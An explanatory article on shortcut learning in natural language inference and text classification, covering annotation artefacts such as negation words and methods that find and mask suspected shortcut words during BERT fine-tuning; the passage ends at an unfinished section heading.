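# Masking shortcut words to make language-understanding models more robust

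## Why models latch onto single words, and the idea of hiding them

Masking shortcut words is a way to train text classifiers to depend less on individual words that happen to appear with a particular label in the training data. It is used in natural language understanding, the branch of language processing in which a model reads a text, often a pair of sentences, and picks a label for it. The method hides the suspect words in a copy of the text and trains the model to give similar answers on both versions.

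The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains some 550,000 sentence pairs and was built starting from photo captions. In one pair, the first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the second is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label is "contradiction", which a reader can work out by comparing the two sentences, because someone who sells sticks takes money for them. But negation words in the second sentence are a strong sign of a contradiction in this corpus, so a model that has learned this pattern can give the right answer from the word "not" alone, without using the first sentence.

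### The task, and the people who wrote the examples

Researchers call this task natural language inference. The first sentence is the premise, the second is the hypothesis, and the model chooses among three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it might be true.

The shortcut comes from the way people produced the data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how this was done for MultiNLI (or MNLI), a successor to SNLI with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. A crowd worker saw one premise and wrote three hypotheses to go with it: one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. A group of 387 people did the writing and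 the later checking, an average of more than a thousand hypotheses per person.

People who write hundreds of false sentences develop habits, and the quickest way to make a false sentence is to negate a true one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how strongly each word is associated with each label and found "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" among the strong indicators of contradiction. They call such traces of workers' habits annotation artefacts. Workers also contradicted captions that described an activity by writing that the person was asleep. For entailments they replaced a specific noun with a vaguer one ("animal" for "dog"), and for neutral sentences they added a reason or a purpose. The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example turned two dogs running through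 a field into "animals outdoors", which Gururangan and colleagues think probably primed the workers.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, put figures on single words. For a word $w$ and a label $l$ they computed

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of the word's occurrences in hypotheses that come with that label. A word with no bearing on the label would score about a third for each of the three. In their SNLI counts "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "No" occurred 31 times and scored 0.84 for contradiction, and "sleeping" scored 0.88 over 108 occurrences.

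Later projects tried to keep writers from introducing shortcut words in the first place. For *OCNLI* (2020), a Chinese inference dataset, writers had to supply three hypotheses per label instead of one, on the theory that the second and third would take more thought. Some writers were also encouraged to use fewer negation words, with a bonus for good work.

### How much models rely on the shortcut

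Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always guessing the commonest label gives 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing. Poliak and colleagues ran a neural model over the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the commonest-label guess on six. One of the exceptions is instructive. In a dataset called MPE, people judged ready-made hypotheses instead of inventing them to fit a label. The words there are far less lopsided, and the hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing. (Poliak and colleagues caution that they found no general rule tying the size of the effect to the way a dataset came about.)

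These experiments show that the shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences takes it. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests this fairly directly by giving RoBERTa, a close relative of the BERT model described below, premises that carry no useful information. A model that depended on the premise should then do about equally badly on all hypotheses. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on hypotheses with known artefacts than on hypotheses without them, where it fell below chance.

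The effect looks milder for negation. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) tested BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, on the MNLI validation pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are labelled entailment. The model scored 78.5% on these pairs, compared with 84.4% on the whole validation set. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw a negation word would have scored zero, so BERT probably treats negation as one piece of evidence rather than as a fixed rule. This still causes errors where the other evidence is weak. For example, one MNLI premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis claims that the money was "still not enough to solve the problem". The correct label is neutral, because the premise doesn't say whether the money was enough, but "not" pushes the model towards contradiction.

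Shortcuts occur well beyond language. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars in the training pictures are always in the top right or bottom left corner. The network learns these positions, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but guesses at random when the positions change.

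A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and a shortcut word is a single word that a model uses as a shortcut. Test data is in-distribution if it is drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A shortcut can't be detected from in-distribution accuracy, because the same pattern holds in the training set and the test set. MNLI's own test sets have this problem because the same pool of workers, with the same habits, wrote the hypotheses for both training and testing.

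### What happens inside the classifier

Most research on hiding shortcut words uses BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each vector depends on the text on both sides of its token. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

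BERT is first pretrained on unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned. During pretraining, the model has to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from their surroundings. A special MASK token replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because MASK does not appear in ordinary fine-tuning, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch between the two stages. When researchers later hide shortcut words behind the same token, they rely on the encoder having already processed many sentences with missing words.

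Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained encoder to a task with labels. Premise and hypothesis go in as one sequence, with a separator between them and an extra token, CLS (for "classification"), at the front. The final vector of the CLS token, $C$, serves as a summary of the whole sequence. One new layer with weights $W$ turns it into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(C W^{T}).$$

Training then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

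This loss is low whenever the model gives the correct label a high probability, whatever the model based its answer on. A model with no information gives each label a probability of one third and has a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10, on every example. Suppose it then learns only that "no" goes with contradiction 84% of the time, as in the SNLI figures above. When it sees "no" in a hypothesis, it gives contradiction a probability of 0.84 and each of the other labels 0.08. If the exceptions divide evenly between the other two labels, its average loss on hypotheses with "no" is about 0.55, half what it was, even though the model hasn't used the premise.

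Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* that BERT-type models pick up shortcut features very early in training. Besides negation words, these features include stop words, numbers and punctuation, which carry little information about how two sentences relate but appear often enough with one label to help a model predict it.

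### The method in four steps

Gururangan and colleagues explain why removing the examples that contain a shortcut may not work. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so a model can learn to treat "no" as a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Deletion also removes pairs from which the model could have learned about meaning. These problems have led to interest in methods that keep the data and change the training.

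Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR* (short for divergence-based regularisation), set out the procedure in a form that is easy to follow:

1. Find the words. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way processes each training text, and each word gets an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The few words with the highest scores count as suspected shortcut words.
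2. Hide them. The text as it stands is the full input. A second version, the masked copy, has those words hidden.
3. Align the two predictions. A new model learns the correct labels from the full input with the usual cross-entropy loss. An additional penalty, the alignment loss, grows as its predictions on the full input and on the masked copy diverge.
4. Test the result, both in-distribution and on challenge sets, where a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

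Suppose step 1 picks out "not" in the bamboo pair. The masked hypothesis then reads that the woman "is ___ taking money for any of her sticks". The hope is that a model can give the same answer on both versions only by using what they share, which is the premise and the rest of the hypothesis. In this pair, though, "not" is part of the meaning as well as a shortcut.

Li and colleagues intend the method for encoders that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, and today's large generative models may not rely on single words as heavily. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that these models handle negation in inference by checking whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event and whether negation makes them conflict, which requires using both sentences.

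### Other remedies, and another kind of masking

Experiments on word masking usually compare it with older remedies that start from a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone (for example, from the hypothesis without the premise). Example reweighting gives less weight to training examples that this model gets right. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a version of this as a baseline, in which each example's weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The paper's own method builds on the product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities of the main model and the bias-only model during training and then uses the main model alone. The bias-only model already accounts for the shortcut, so the main model gains little from learning it too.

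Both remedies can reduce accuracy on in-distribution data, because the main model learns less from examples that can be solved with the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed confidence regularisation to avoid this drop. It trains the main model on a teacher model's predictions, which are first scaled to be less confident where the bias-only model does well.

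Li and colleagues object that a bias-only model is limited by its builder's knowledge of the shortcuts in the data. Someone has to suspect that the hypothesis or the negation words offer a shortcut before training a model on them. With attribution scores, the search needs no human guess, which is arguably the main attraction of the approach. DBR still trains a bias-only model, but on the words found by attribution, and uses it to decide how often to hide those words in each example.

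Masking shortcut words hides words in the input and leaves every weight and neuron in place. It does so only during training, so the finished model reads the full text. The name can cause confusion with methods that mask parts of the network. Meissner and colleagues search a fine-tuned BERT for the weights that produce biased outputs and set them to zero. Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, estimate how strongly each neuron in BERT carries the effect of an artefact and set the activations, or output values, of the top 700 to zero. Both methods leave the input text complete.

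## Choosing the words to hide

The scores used to choose which words to hide come from word counts in the training data or from a model already fine-tuned on that data. Counts take little compute, but they can't show whether a model uses a word. A model's scores are better evidence of that, but they are also high for informative words, and much of the work on this step has tried to separate these from shortcut words.

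### Counting words in the training data

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, describe a training method that hides keywords and teaches the model to restore them. One of their two ways of finding keywords is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a standard measure from document search. They join all the training texts of a class $c$ into one long document $X_c$, so a dataset with $C$ classes becomes $C$ documents. The score of a word $t$ is then

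$$s(t) = \max_{c}\; \text{tf}(t, X_c)\cdot \log\frac{C}{C_t}, \qquad \text{tf}(t, X_c) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{n_t}{n_{\max}},$$

where $C_t$ is the number of classes in which the word occurs, $n_t$ is its count in $X_c$ and $n_{\max}$ is the count of the commonest word there. The first factor always lies between 0.5 and 1. The second ranges much more widely, so it largely decides the ranking.

TF-IDF can rank uninformative words highly and miss shortcut words. In a set of Amazon reviews with 50 product classes, a word that occurs in only one class gets a second factor of $\log 50$, about 3.9, however rare it is. Moon and colleagues found that the top ten words included "305" and "forerunner", which they call uninformative. A word that occurs in every class scores zero, because its second factor is $\log 1 = 0$. In natural language inference, this would include "not", the best-known shortcut word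 in the field, because it occurs under all three labels.

Local mutual information handles "not" better, because it measures how unevenly a word is spread over the labels and doesn't require it to be absent from any of them:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are the word $w$ in a text with label $l$. The ratio compares how often the label accompanies this word with how often the label accompanies any word. In an invented example, a third of 1,000 word occurrences are in contradictions. "Not" occurs 40 times, 30 of them in contradictions, and scores $0.030 \times \log(0.75/0.333)$, or about 0.024. "Never" occurs 8 times, always in contradictions, and scores $0.008 \times \log 3$, or about 0.009. A ranking by $p(l \mid w)$ alone would put "never" first because it is the more reliable sign of a contradiction.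 Local mutual information puts "not" first because it is more frequent.

Favoring frequent words makes some sense, since a frequent shortcut word affects more training examples, but it also ranks ordinary function words higher. Li and colleagues computed the measure for MNLI, but only for words already selected using a model-based score, so the values describe those words rather than the whole corpus.

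| Contradiction | LMI × 1,000 | Entailment | LMI × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 22.7 | the | 8.88 |
| no | 22.3 | and | 2.65 |
| never | 11.7 | can | 1.25 |
| don | 3.87 | many | 0.93 |
| didn | 2.63 | good | 0.89 |
| cannot | 1.23 | great | 0.58 |

("Don" and "didn" are what remains of "don't" and "didn't" after BERT's tokeniser splits them.) The contradiction column looks like a list of shortcut words. The entailment column is less convincing, because "the" and "and" give almost no information about whether one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues therefore removed the words that were in the top ten for both labels and trained again. Accuracy on HANS, a challenge set for MNLI models, rose from 68.6% to 68.9%, and accuracy on MNLI itself stayed the same. The gain is too small to support much of a conclusion, but hiding these words evidently wasn't helping.

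### Scores from a trained model

Attention is the model-based score that takes the least computation. In each layer of an encoder such as BERT, a token's new vector is a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors. The attention weights, which are positive and add up to one, determine how much each token contributes. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. The classifier uses only the final vector of the CLS token, so the natural weights to look at are those that determine how much the other tokens contribute to CLS in the last layer.

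Moon and colleagues fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, run every training text through it and collect these weights. If $a_i$ is the weight on the token in position $i$ of text $x$, the score of a word $t$ is

$$s(t) = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{n_{t,x}} \sum_{i:\,t_i = t} \frac{a_i}{\lVert a \rVert},$$

where $n_{t,x}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The inner part averages over those occurrences, and the outer sum runs over all texts, so frequent words have an advantage here too. On the Amazon reviews this picks out words such as "watch" and "chips", which at least have something to do with the products. Beyond the fine-tuning, the cost is one pass through the model per text.

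The weights are easy to over-interpret. By the last layer, each token's vector contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight on "film" may be due to the word "dreadful" next to it. The weights also don't show which label a word favours.

Moon and colleagues compared their two selectors, TF-IDF and attention, with a random choice of words. In one test, BERT had to recognise reviews of product classes it had never seen, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. When trained to restore hidden words, BERT scored 80.5 with random words, 81.3 with words chosen by TF-IDF and 83.3 with words chosen by attention. A second test trained BERT on one set of reviews and measured its sentiment accuracy on another. Attention beat random choice in four of six pairings but lost in the two where the training data were food reviews. In one of those two, BERT was tested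 on the film-review sentences of SST-2 (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and reached 64.6% with no hidden words, 78.8% with random ones and 75.6% with those chosen by attention. Some of the benefit of masking seems to come from hiding any words at all, so a selector should be considered useful only if it beats random choice.

Li and colleagues use Integrated Gradients instead. A gradient measures how much the probability of a label would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The gradient at the real input can be misleading. Suppose a model's confidence depends only on a number $x$, rising from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then staying flat. For a word with $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, although removing the word would take the confidence from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the example, the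 gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full effect of the word.

For a real text the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the word vectors $x$ of the text and a baseline $x_{\text{base}}$ in which every vector is zero.
2. Construct $m$ inputs at equal steps between the baseline and the text.
3. At each of them, compute the gradient of $f_y$, the model's probability for the correct label.
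4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between text and baseline:

$$g = (x - x_{\text{base}})\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x} f_y\!\left(x_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x_{\text{base}})\right).$$

5. This gives a whole vector for each token. Its length (the square root of the sum of its squared components) is the token's attribution score.

Li and colleagues then take the three highest-scoring tokens in each text as its suspected shortcut words. Scoring each text takes $m$ gradient computations. With 100 steps, the 392,702 training pairs of MNLI would need about 39 million, but they only have to be scored once.

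Choosing words separately for each text can catch shortcuts that a fixed list would probably miss. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, both sentences contain "we are flying low", and the ordinary model's attribution falls mainly on the name "sweeney", which a count over the corpus would be unlikely to flag. The disadvantage is that the method selects three suspected shortcut words from every text, even one with no shortcut in it.

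### Testing the scores on planted shortcuts

Attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a BERT sentiment prediction in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence and two others give it the lowest. Researchers normally can't tell which method is right because they don't know what the model used, so the team planted its own shortcuts.

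The experiments used three English datasets with two labels each: SST-2 (film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each dataset. Each added example was a copy of a real text with an artificial token inserted at a random position and the label set to match the token, regardless of the text's content. For example, "#0" always meant label 0 and "#1" always meant label 1. In one harder version, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In a second, the order of two tokens determined the label.

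Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned to use the planted tokens. BERT trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right on test texts with planted tokens, while BERT trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts. The first model must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should rank them highest. They measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words.

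| Method, applied to BERT | SST-2, one token | IMDB, one token | Toxicity, one token | Lowest of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, MASK baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

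The simplest method, which computes a single gradient per text, performs best. LIME needs far more computation because it hides random subsets of the words thousands of times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction. The gradient method's precision depends heavily on how the gradient is condensed into one number. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead of taking its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel when averaged. For example, a vector with components 3 and −3 has an average of zero but a length of about 4.2.

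These results raise doubts about the method of Li and colleagues, who apply Integrated Gradients to BERT with the zero baseline, one of the worst settings in the table. However, Li and colleagues take the length of each token's attribution vector instead of adding up its components, as Bastings and colleagues did, and this may avoid the cancellation. Bastings and colleagues did not test that combination, so we don't know whether it finds planted shortcuts. They also left attention out of the comparison.

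The ranking also depends on the model. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word, Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline found single planted tokens almost every time, while the length of the gradient scored only 0.37 on the toxicity data. A selector that works for BERT therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on a different architecture. Planted tokens are also easy to find because they completely determine the label. A method that finds "#0" could still miss "not" in MNLI, which does not completely determine the label.

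### Telling shortcut words from informative ones

Even a perfect attribution score wouldn't distinguish shortcuts from words that should influence the prediction, because it only measures how much influence a word had. Li and colleagues give the example "The movie I saw last night is so excellent." A good sentiment model should rely on "excellent", so the word gets a high score and goes on the list of suspected shortcuts. Hiding it would remove a needed word, one without which even a person couldn't determine the correct label.

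In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) start from a fine-tuned BERT classifier and try to remove such words with three successive filters.

To score a word's importance, Wang and colleagues multiply the attention from the CLS token to the word by the probability of the predicted label, then average over the corpus. After normalising and taking the logarithm, they subtract a penalty $\lambda/\log(1 + c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the word's frequency and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A word that occurs once gets about ten times the penalty of a word that occurs a thousand times, which stops rare words from reaching the top by accident. They say the choice of $\lambda$ matters little, but the top 50 words at $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$ have only 56% in common.

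One method for finding shortcut words computes each word's importance score on two datasets for the same task, rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. "Great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, so its difference is small. "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, so its larger difference moves it up the list of suspected shortcuts.

The comparison wrongly flags informative words that belong to one domain, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, so the researchers test each remaining suspect by replacing it with synonyms. They collect the synonyms from word vectors and two databases, substitute them in every sentence containing the suspect, and measure the change in accuracy. If the model understands "delicious", it should predict about as well with a synonym, so they remove a word from the list when accuracy hardly changes. In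 one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

To check the result, Wang and colleagues showed each word in sample sentences to three crowd workers and asked, "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". A word counted as a shortcut if the answer was "no". The table gives the share of confirmed shortcuts among the top 50 words after each filter.

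| Dataset | Importance | + comparison | + synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (restaurants and other businesses) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first column, 49 of the 50 most important words on SST-2 were not shortcuts, which confirms the worry about "excellent". The synonym filter accounts for most of the gain in precision on SST-2 and Yelp. Even after it, two thirds of the SST-2 list are words that annotators thought did determine the sentiment, so hiding the whole list would hide many needed words. The kitchen reviews are much easier because their top words are mostly brands and utensils, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". Replacing attention with Integrated Gradients in the first filter made little difference, with final precision of 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.60 on Yelp.

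The annotators' verdicts are debatable. The confirmed SST-2 shortcuts include "recycled", which is arguably a complaint in a film review. The annotators judged only whether a word *should* matter, so the figures don't measure how strongly the model relied on it. Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in film reviews, so the number the filters missed is unknown.

A second experiment avoids this last difficulty. It uses short biographies of surgeons and other physicians. Earlier researchers had removed most of the biographies of female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender would predict the job. This made twelve words, such as "she" and "mr.", shortcut words by design. Six of them were among the top ten words that Wang and colleagues extracted, and nine were among the top 50.

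The comparison across datasets is the weakest step for natural language inference, a task Wang and colleagues did not test. It can expose a shortcut only if the second dataset lacks it. SNLI and MNLI share the negation shortcut, so comparing them would make "not" look like a legitimately useful word. In their own masking experiments, Wang and colleagues hid only words that human annotators had confirmed as shortcuts.

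Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, replace the second dataset with the pretrained model as it was before fine-tuning. Their idea is that a shortcut word loses its meaning during fine-tuning and drifts towards words that really do express the label. They feed a word to the model on its own and find the 100 words with the most similar vectors, once before fine-tuning and once after. A reference classifier $f^{*}$ then gives each neighbour a probability for one of the two labels, and the spuriousness score is the average change:

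$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left| f^{*}(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{before}}) - f^{*}(\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{after}})\right|, \qquad K = 100.$$

They tested this on RoBERTa with Amazon reviews, after removing every positive review that contained the word "movie". The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards. "Movie" scored 67.4 (apparently in percentage points), compared with 0.09 when they fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews. "Film", which they had not used to filter the reviews, scored 0.03 both times.

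This could help with "excellent". If its neighbours were already positive words before fine-tuning, they can't change much, and the score should stay low. But the planted correlations were perfect, which makes the drift easy to see. The reference classifier in these tests also came from data without the planted shortcut, and someone looking for unknown shortcuts wouldn't have such data. The score is also computed for each word in isolation, and "not" may behave quite differently alone than in a sentence.

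### Patterns that are not single words

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) allow shortcuts to be patterns other than single words. They give GPT-4o, a large language model, small batches of training texts without the labels and prompt it for surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether a hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reviews the code for mistakes.

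Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the code on 5,000 MNLI examples and kept a pattern only if it appeared with one label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. GPT-4o had proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and broken code left 172, then the statistical tests and a final ranking reduced these to ten.

The next step is a causal check of whether the classifier uses each pattern, since it may not use every pattern in the data. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without access to the original label. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the suspicious label then falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. By this test, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa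 six. The whole procedure cost about $9.50 in language-model fees. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half of them from MNLI, and found that 94 had kept their label.

This check handles words like "excellent" differently. Instead of hiding the word, which removes the evidence for the label, it rewrites the text to say the same thing in other words. If the model still gives the right answer, it wasn't depending on that word. On SST-2 and IMDB, the statistics flagged many sentiment words, but the causal check found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. The results are less reassuring on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect there, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. The check counts this as a shortcut, but insults are a large part of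 what makes a comment toxic, and a model trained with all of them hidden might well get worse.

The test of the one MNLI pattern that neither model seemed to exploit was probably too small to detect an effect. In this pattern, the premise has a word such as "always" or "every" and the hypothesis has one such as "never" or "no", which multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable rewrites for it, and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as for negation words. They conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the three patterns that BERT exploited and RoBERTa didn't are better evidence for this.

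In their prompt to GPT-4o, Ravuru and Srivastava distinguish three kinds of pattern. The table gives an MNLI example of each and how much BERT's probability for the associated label fell when the pattern was removed.

| Kind | What it depends on | Example from MNLI | Label | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | particular words or characters | a negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.9 |
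| Structural | measurable properties such as length | hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 11.1 |
| Relational | the content of one sentence compared with the other | more than two words in common | entailment | 15.0 |

The falls are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because a rewrite often removes several patterns at once. Even so, negation words, which get the most attention in the literature on shortcut words, had a smaller measured effect on BERT than length or word overlap.

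A search that scores words one at a time is poorly suited to finding these other two kinds of shortcut, word overlap and length. Take the premise "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor thanked the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that relies on overlap will wrongly predict entailment. No single word is responsible, so an attribution method has to spread the credit over "doctor", "thanked" and "lawyer", which are all ordinary words that the meaning depends on. Hiding one of them leaves most of the overlap in place. A length shortcut is even harder to find this way, because if each hidden word is replaced by a placeholder, the masked copy is as long as the full input, and a model that relies on length can give the same answer to both.

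## Building the masked copy: which examples, how often, and what fills the gap

A researcher with a list of suspected shortcut words must still decide how often to hide them and what to put in their place. Both decisions matter mainly because the list contains mistakes. If every listed word really were a shortcut word, hiding all of them all the time would do little harm.

### Hard, random and soft masking

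Hard masking hides the selected words in every training example. Li and colleagues mask the three highest-scoring tokens in each text, so "The movie I saw last night is so excellent" loses a third of its words, probably including "excellent". The masked copy also stays the same in every pass through the training data.

MASKER instead masks keywords at random. Moon and colleagues start with a list of ten times as many keywords as there are classes, and hide each keyword in a text independently with a probability of 0.5. A text with three keywords therefore has eight equally likely masked copies, including one with all three visible and one with all three hidden. Over many passes, the model trains on text with each keyword both present and absent, so a word listed by mistake does less harm.

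Moon and colleagues train the model to restore the hidden keywords in these masked texts, which worked better than training it to predict the correct labels from them. In another copy, they mask each non-keyword with a probability of 0.9 and train the model to give every class the same probability, because a few keywords without context shouldn't justify a confident answer.

MASKER hides keywords with the same fixed probability in every text, whether the text contains a strong shortcut or none. Soft masking gives each example its own probability, based on its shortcut degree, which is an estimate of how well a model can solve the example from its shortcut words alone.

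### Estimating the shortcut degree

Du and colleagues calculated a shortcut degree in 2021 by adding two measurements for each training example:

- $u$ is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attribution scores is among the top 5% of words by local mutual information, and 0 otherwise.
- $v$ compares the attribution scores after the first pass through the training data with those of the finished model. It is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional, or 0 if the two versions of the model predict different labels.

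The score $v$ is included because models learn shortcuts early, so if a model's use of the words hardly changes after the first pass, it probably learned a shortcut. The shortcut degree $b$ is the sum of $u$ and $v$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For BERT-base, $u$ was 1 in 51.3% of MNLI examples and 26.9% of examples in FEVER, a dataset in which the model judges whether evidence supports or refutes a claim.

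Du and colleagues didn't use $b$ to hide words. They used it to soften the predictions of a teacher model, from which a second model then learned. If the teacher gives label $j$ the probability $p_j$, the softened probability is

$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}.$$

At $b = 0$ the prediction doesn't change, and at $b = 1$ every label gets the same probability. With $b = 0.5$, a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). One weakness is that an easy example can have a high shortcut degree without containing a shortcut. For example, the word "excellent" predicts a good review throughout training, and the model should use it.

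DBR replaces both measurements with a bias-only model. Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each text, take the BERT encodings of the three suspected shortcut words and join them into one long vector.
2. Feed this vector to the bias-only model, a small network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which has trained for a single pass on a few thousand examples at most.
3. Compute the variance of its output probabilities. If there are $K$ labels with probabilities $p_j$ and mean $\bar p$, the variance for example $i$ is

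$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j - \bar p)^2.$$

4. Rescale the variance within the batch, the small group of examples that the model processes together:

$$\hat s_i^2 = \frac{s_i^2 - \min_j s_j^2}{\max_j s_j^2 - \min_j s_j^2}.$$

5. Hide each of the three words with the probability $\hat s_i^2$, drawing again in every pass through the data.

The variance is high when the bias-only model is confident, because one probability is then far from the others. The table shows the calculation for an invented batch of three examples.

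| Example | Output of the bias-only model | Variance | Masking probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.314 | 1 |
| B | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.241 | 0.75 |
| C | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.023 | 0 |

Example A always loses its three words, and example C never loses any. Example B loses all three about 42% of the time. One time in 64 it loses none, so its masked copy is identical to the full input.

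These probabilities depend on which examples share a batch. If we replace C with an example whose output is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), with a variance of 0.163, B's masking probability falls from 0.75 to 0.52, although B hasn't changed. The new example's probability is zero, even though the bias-only model is 80% confident about it. In the batches of 18 that Li and colleagues use, the example with the highest variance always has its words masked, and the one with the lowest never does. They rescale to get values between 0 and 1, but dividing by the largest possible variance, which is one third for three labels, would also do this. A, B and C would then get 0.94, 0.72 and 0.07 in any batch.

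A more serious problem is that soft masking may not protect needed words. Li and colleagues introduced it partly because hard masking might hide "excellent", but a bias-only model can confidently predict a good review from that word. When it does, the variance is high and soft masking hides the word nearly every time. Soft masking does protect texts whose top three words barely help predict the label. Hiding those words would damage the text for no clear benefit, but sparing them doesn't separate shortcut words from informative ones.

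### How three words could give 97% accuracy

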